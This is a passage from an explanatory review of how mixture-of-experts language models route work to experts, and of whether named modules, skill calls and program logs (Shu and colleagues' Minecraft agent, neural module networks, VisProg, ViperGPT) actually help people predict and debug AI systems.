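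The effects also varied by category. Steering raised words about emotion by 71%, but legal words by only 19% and social words by 3%. These tests therefore support the descriptions of certain experts in one small model, but they can't show that most experts can be described this way. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't claim that the results hold for larger models or for experts with more complex outputs.

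### How training affects specialisation

It is hard to judge how well a router divides the work on ordinary text, because nobody knows the right division. Falke and colleagues made the right division fairly obvious by training models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, such as Thai, Hebrew and Korean. Most of the models had one layer of 32 experts and ran four per token, so each language could have four experts to itself.

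They also built a reference router that sends tokens to their language's own experts. Routing every token by language gave worse predictions than learned routing. The best version routed only about half the tokens by language and used learned routing for the rest, such as digits and punctuation, which occur in all the languages. It predicted text better than any learned router they tried. Even in a case designed for specialisation, then, prediction improves when many tokens are not tied to an expert for their domain.

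Falke and colleagues measured specialisation by "routing purity", the share of an expert's language-specific tokens that are in its most common language, averaged over all experts. An expert contributes 0.7 if 70% of those tokens are Thai. Across 98 settings, purity depended strongly on how much text the router had to balance at once. If it has to use all 32 experts evenly within a single Thai article, it must send Thai tokens to all of them. When the balance only has to hold across 64 sequences in several languages, the router can send each language to its own experts and still keep the total load even.

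Two models trained on the same text can therefore have very different usage records because of an engineering choice. In Falke and colleagues' larger models, which had 9.6 billion parameters, balancing over more text also improved predictions. But clearer specialisation doesn't always come with a large difference in performance. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports an experiment in which ordinary training spread each task over many experts. Adding a loss term that rewards routing by task sent most of each task to one expert, and accuracy stayed about the same. The usage record of a model trained this way is much easier to read, but only because its designers decided in advance what the tasks were.

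### Whether the choice of experts matters

Engmann and colleagues could remove seven of OLMoE's eight active experts from an early or middle layer with little effect on its predictions. But *Training-Free Halving* shows that the router's choices can matter a great deal when taken together.

*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tests this on one model by changing the routing while always running eight experts. Keeping the chosen experts but ignoring their weights raised perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, by 50%. Choosing experts at random raised it by 1,667%. Running the wrong experts adds wrong outputs, which can do more damage than removing a few right ones from a single layer. So the set of active experts contains important information even when no single expert seems essential.

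The router doesn't always choose the best available set of experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* compares the chosen experts with other sets of the same size for the same token. The router's choices were good on tokens that the model predicted confidently. But on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning problems, all four models tested consistently had other sets that would have predicted the next token better. Ordinary training evaluates only the experts that run, so it never directly compares them with the alternatives. An expert's absence from the record of a new task therefore doesn't show that it had nothing useful to contribute.

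### Training only the experts a task uses

Fine-tuning is a practical way to test usage records. If a task relies mainly on a few experts, training only those experts should be enough. *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (2024) introduced this method as Expert-Specialized Fine-Tuning. It scores experts by their average routing weight on the new task, or by how often the router picks them, and trains only the top ones. Depending on the task, it selected an average of 2 to 15 of the 66 experts in a layer, with fewer for specialised tasks such as mathematics and translation. *ExpertWeave* (2025) summarises the results as close or equal to those of training the whole model, although the method trains only about 5% to 15% of the experts.

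Manzoni tested a similar idea with LoRA adapters. He attached them either to all the experts or to the most used quarter in each layer and repeated the training eight times for each condition. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Task | All experts | Busiest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Database queries | 39.6% | 39.9% |
| OLMoE | School mathematics | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| OLMoE | Common sense | 80.5% | 80.7% |
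| Qwen1.5-MoE | Database queries | 52.0% | 51.1% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | School mathematics | 59.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Common sense | 88.5% | 89.3% |

Training the busiest quarter of the experts worked about as well as training everything. When Manzoni chose the same number of experts at random, accuracy was about 2.5 points lower, so the usage record helps identify which experts to train. But the gap is small, which suggests that much of the improvement doesn't depend on choosing the right experts. In every condition, he also trained the attention layers, the routers and any experts that run on every token. Training only these parts would show how much they contribute by themselves.

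Choosing the busiest experts to train would make sense even if they had no special connection with the task's content, because an expert that handles more tokens gets more training examples, and a change to it affects more of the output. The method's success is therefore evidence that usage predicts where training has an effect, but not that those experts already had the skills the task needs.

The new solution also depends on the frozen experts, because tokens can still go to them. Before fine-tuning, the busiest quarter of OLMoE's experts handled 53% of the work on the database task in the first layer and about 75% in later layers. The remaining quarter to half went to experts that the training did not change.

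## Do named modules help people understand and predict a system?

The expert modules in a language model are only numbered, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one does. Some designers name their modules from the start, which makes the record of which modules the system used much easier to read. But people who read that record may still be no better than anyone else at predicting what the system will do or finding its mistakes.

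### An agent that calls skills by name

The game-playing agent of Shu and colleagues can use an earlier skill only by naming it. It moves around two small rooms in Minecraft, a game made of blocks. It learns 24 tasks, which are to find, get, put down or stack blocks in each of six colours. Each task has a two-word instruction, such as "Get blue". The agent learns all the "find" tasks first, then "get", "put" and "stack". From the second stage on, it works as follows:

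1. A switch chooses between calling an earlier skill and acting directly.
2. For a call, another part of the network picks two words, such as "Find blue". The policy from the previous stage then carries out that instruction until it finishes or gives up.
3. For a direct action, a third part picks a basic move, such as "turn left" or "pick up".
4. The switch chooses again, based on what the agent now sees.

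The previous stage's policy can make calls too, so calls can be nested. To carry out "Stack blue", the agent calls "Get blue", "Find blue" and "Put blue". "Get blue" calls "Find blue" and then acts directly, and "Put blue" takes a single move, "put down". Each stage trains only the new parts, so the reused parameters stay frozen.

The design gives every call a name, but it doesn't guarantee that the skill performs the task it is named after. Shu and colleagues rewarded each skill for completing that task, and in the training rooms it nearly always does. They then removed the wall between the rooms and tested the same agent in the larger space.

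| Task | Success in a small room | Success in the larger room |
|---|---|---|
| Find | 99.5% | 72.3% |
| Get | 97.0% | 64.8% |
| Put | 100% | 100% |
| Stack | 95.5% | 61.3% |

A log of calls would list "Find blue" in both rooms, although the skill fails much more often in the larger one. In one sample plan, the agent calls the same "find" skill twice in a row because the first call didn't complete the task. A reader can learn from the log that the first call was not enough, but only by looking at what came next.

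The names were more reliable in another test. Shu and colleagues trained the "get" tasks in rooms that contained only the target block, then added blocks of other colours. The agent still succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 29% for a network that couldn't call earlier skills. The researchers attribute this to the "find" skill, which could already tell the colours apart.

The log also doesn't show why the agent made a call. The choice depends partly on what the agent sees and partly on a table of which calls followed which in earlier successful games. The program multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose that, from the current view, the network gives "Get blue" a probability of 0.6 and "Find blue" 0.4, but the table gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the agent calls "Find blue" 86% of the time. Someone reading the log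 might assume that the agent couldn't see a blue block, when the call was mostly due to the table.

People supplied much of the structure that makes the log readable. Shu and colleagues wrote the instructions, defined a reward for each task and chose the order of training. The agent learned when to call a skill and which one to call. The researchers hope to automate the order of training, but if a system discovered its own skills, somebody would still have to name them.

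Their evidence that people can interpret the agent is a set of sample plans, with no user test. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) classes the agent's policy, and those in 19 other works on hierarchical policies, as "inherently understandable". Twelve of the 20 works focus on interpretability. The category depends on the policy's form, so a work can belong to it without evidence that people understand the policy better.

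### A test with users

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* that researchers often called modular networks more interpretable without testing this on people. They tested it with a neural module network that answers questions about computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. Its modules have names such as "find", "transform" and "compare". At each step the network runs every module and takes a weighted average of the results, but after training one module usually gets over 98% of the weight. A display can therefore show one module name per step without leaving out much.

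Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, saw examples from two versions of the modular network and from MAC, a network that works in steps but has no separate modules. One of the modular versions had learned to copy module sequences supplied by experts. The paper doesn't report how many workers took part. For each network, workers rated how clearly they understood the steps in 200 examples, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In a second test, they looked at 100 correct and 100 incorrect attempts by each network, with the final answer hidden, and judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

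| Network | Clarity | Workers' predictions that were right | Network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, with experts' sequences | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Modular, without them | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

The workers clearly found the modular networks easier to follow, but the evidence that they could predict these networks better is weak. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the workers were clearly more accurate than that only for the version without experts' sequences. Their accuracy was six points higher for that version than for MAC, but with 200 judgements per network, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 16 points. A study would need about 1,050 judgements per network to detect a true difference of six points 80% of the time.

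The network with the highest clarity rating had the lowest prediction score. Hu and colleagues suspect that it learned to produce the sequences experts expect without solving the problem that way. That would fit Subramanian and colleagues' finding that modules often don't perform the tasks they are named for. But the gap between the two modular versions is small enough to be chance. Either way, a high clarity rating is not evidence that people can predict a network.

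Even the best prediction score would be of limited use in practice, where failures are much rarer than in the test. The version without experts' sequences gets about 70 of every 1,000 questions wrong. If workers recognised 62.5% of failures and 62.5% of successes, they would flag 44 of the 70 wrong answers and 349 right ones, so only about one flag in nine would mark a real failure.

The test also can't show how much the names helped. For each step, the modular display gave the module's name, the words of the question it used most, and a map of the parts of the picture it picked out. The MAC display had words and maps but no names. It also had 12 steps every time, more than the modular network's average, which could have made it harder to follow. To test the names alone, one could show workers the same network's steps with and without names.

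### Agreement with an expert's plan

In *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) built a similar network for questions that require facts from two documents. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. A "find" module should locate the woman, Shirley Temple, and a "relocate" module should then look for her position. For questions that compare two people, the last step should be "compare".

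They assigned each type of question the sequence of modules an expert would use, and counted how often the network's sequence matched. They used no human judges. The network's sequence matched on 99.9% of questions like the one about Shirley Temple, but on only 68.6% of comparison questions with yes-or-no answers. Using BERT, a pretrained language network, to represent the text raised the second figure to 96.9%.

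A match shows only that the network picked the expected module names in the expected order, not that the modules did what their names suggest or that the answer depended on them. A version without the "compare" module still got 49.8% of comparison questions exactly right, against 51.2% for the full network, so other parts can evidently do most of what "compare" is supposed to do.

### Programs that call existing models

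In 2022, researchers began using language models to write the programs that neural module networks had assembled with parsers or learned predictors. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) describes VisProg, in which the language model GPT-3 receives an instruction and a few sample programs and writes a new one. For an instruction to hide Nicole Kidman's face, the program calls a face detector, then a module that selects the face matching the name, then one that covers it with an emoji. Some of VisProg's 20 modules are networks that other people had already trained, and the rest are ordinary code. The networks are not trained further, so VisProg too reuses modules with frozen parameters.

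In VisProg, the module names help people read the programs and help GPT-3 write them. Gupta and Kembhavi chose descriptive names so that GPT-3, which never receives the image, could infer what each module does. A misleading name could therefore lead to a wrong program as well as a wrong interpretation.

*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) uses a language model to write ordinary Python code. To work out how many muffins each child in a picture can have, the program finds the muffins and the children, counts both and divides. With eight muffins and two children, it returns 4. Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction".

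The program fixes the order of the steps, which a bare list of modules doesn't, and anyone can inspect the values that pass between them. The modules were also trained separately, so joint training couldn't shift one module's job to another. But the program doesn't guarantee anything about what happens inside a module. If the detector mistakes a cupcake for a muffin, the program will divide the wrong number. Some modules are also very general, such as one that answers any simple question about an image. A program that passes most of the problem to that module explains little.

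*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) describes a correct program that gives a wrong answer. The program has to determine whether a picture contains a plastic laptop or chair. It finds both objects and uses a question-answering network to check whether each is plastic. The laptop is plastic, but the network gives "no" a probability of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30. The paper also reports a manual check of 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets, in which most errors came from the vision networks and very few from the programs. Gupta and Kembhavi had found that incorrect programs were the main source of error on one of these datasets, affecting 16% of examples. If programs have improved since then, reading the program is now less likely to reveal the mistake, and people need to look at the modules' outputs.

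Surís and colleagues also use a form of ablation to test whether a module matters. They replace its output with an uninformative default, such as the whole picture instead of the object it should have found, and measure how much performance drops. This test doesn't require labels for the correct output of every step.

### Logs and finding errors

VisProg produces a "visual rationale", which shows the input and output of every step. Gupta and Kembhavi tested whether it helps people reword instructions that had failed. For example, the rationale might show that the system was searching for an "item", and the user could change this to "kitchen appliance". On a task of naming people and objects in pictures, rewording raised the F1 score from 63.7 to 75.7. On image editing, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 66.4%, or about seven more correct edits out of 107.

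These gains show that people could improve the instructions, but the rationale may not have caused all of the improvement. Someone who saw only a wrong final picture might also have thought of writing "kitchen appliance". The experiment had no group that reworded instructions without seeing the rationale, and Gupta and Kembhavi don't report how many people did the rewording.

Software can also use such records. *VDebugger* (2024) describes a language model trained to find and correct errors in visual programs using step-by-step feedback. The model improved results on six datasets, so the feedback evidently contains useful information about errors, but a person might not be able to extract it.

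*Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (2024) presents a breakdown of errors by module as a benefit for interpretability. If a program crashes, the record shows which call failed, but when a program runs normally and marks the wrong object, only someone who knows the right answer can notice the error.

Research on coding tools includes more direct tests with people. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compares two ways to display the steps of a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code. Twenty people experienced with such agents answered questions about ten recorded sessions, using either the agent's ordinary text log or a visual version. The paper concludes that the visual version helped them find errors and their causes more effectively and efficiently. Both displays showed the same sessions, so the comparison is fairer than one between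 two different networks. But both groups saw some form of log, and it recorded an agent's actions, not calls to learned modules. *TraceView* (2026) reports a smaller study of a similar display, in which five researchers gave feedback on the design.

The length of a record also affects how useful it is. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), participants could follow small generated programs but struggled to judge whether a program was correct when there was a lot of code. They hadn't written the code, so they didn't know its structure well enough to find errors. A log of three calls may therefore help people even if a log of 300 doesn't.

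### How to test a reuse record

None of these studies tested whether showing people which earlier tasks a module came from helps them. Hu and colleagues trained a network whose modules served two tasks, answering questions and locating described objects. But their user study seems to have used versions trained only on questions, since the accuracy figures match, and the display showed only what each module did on the current question. VisProg's visual rationale doesn't mention that its question-answering network was trained on questions about single images, which might be useful to know when a program uses the network to compare two images.

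A better test would show people the same system with and without the reuse record and ask them to predict its failures on a new task. Shu and colleagues' agent would be suitable. Participants would see an instruction, a view of the room and the agent's first few calls, then estimate how likely the agent was to succeed. One group would see only the names of the skills, while a second would also see which tasks and rooms each skill was trained on. Both groups would see the same games, half in small rooms and half in the larger one.

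The record could help people predict failures because it includes training conditions that a module's name leaves out. For example, "Find blue" looks the same in every log, but someone who knows the skill was trained only in small rooms has a reason to expect more failures in a large one.

The experimenters should score probabilities, because yes-or-no predictions could hide this benefit. On "stack" tasks, success is more likely than failure in both rooms, so the best yes-or-no guess is always "success", which would be right 78% of the time with or without the record. The Brier score would show the benefit. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Someone who always said 78% would score 0.169, while someone who said 95.5% for small rooms and 61.3% for the larger one would score 0.140.

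A third group should get a false record, such as one with training scenes from large rooms. If this group predicted failures as well as the second group, then the content of the second group's record did not help. Liu and colleagues used random adapters for a similar purpose when they tested whether borrowed skills improved a network.

Participants could do well just by learning that large rooms are harder, without understanding how the agent uses its skills. The experimenters could also disable one skill and ask participants which tasks the agent will now fail. Without "Find blue", for example, the agent might still put down a block it is already holding but be unable to stack two. If the reuse record also improved these predictions, that would be much better evidence that it helps people understand how the agent solves a task.
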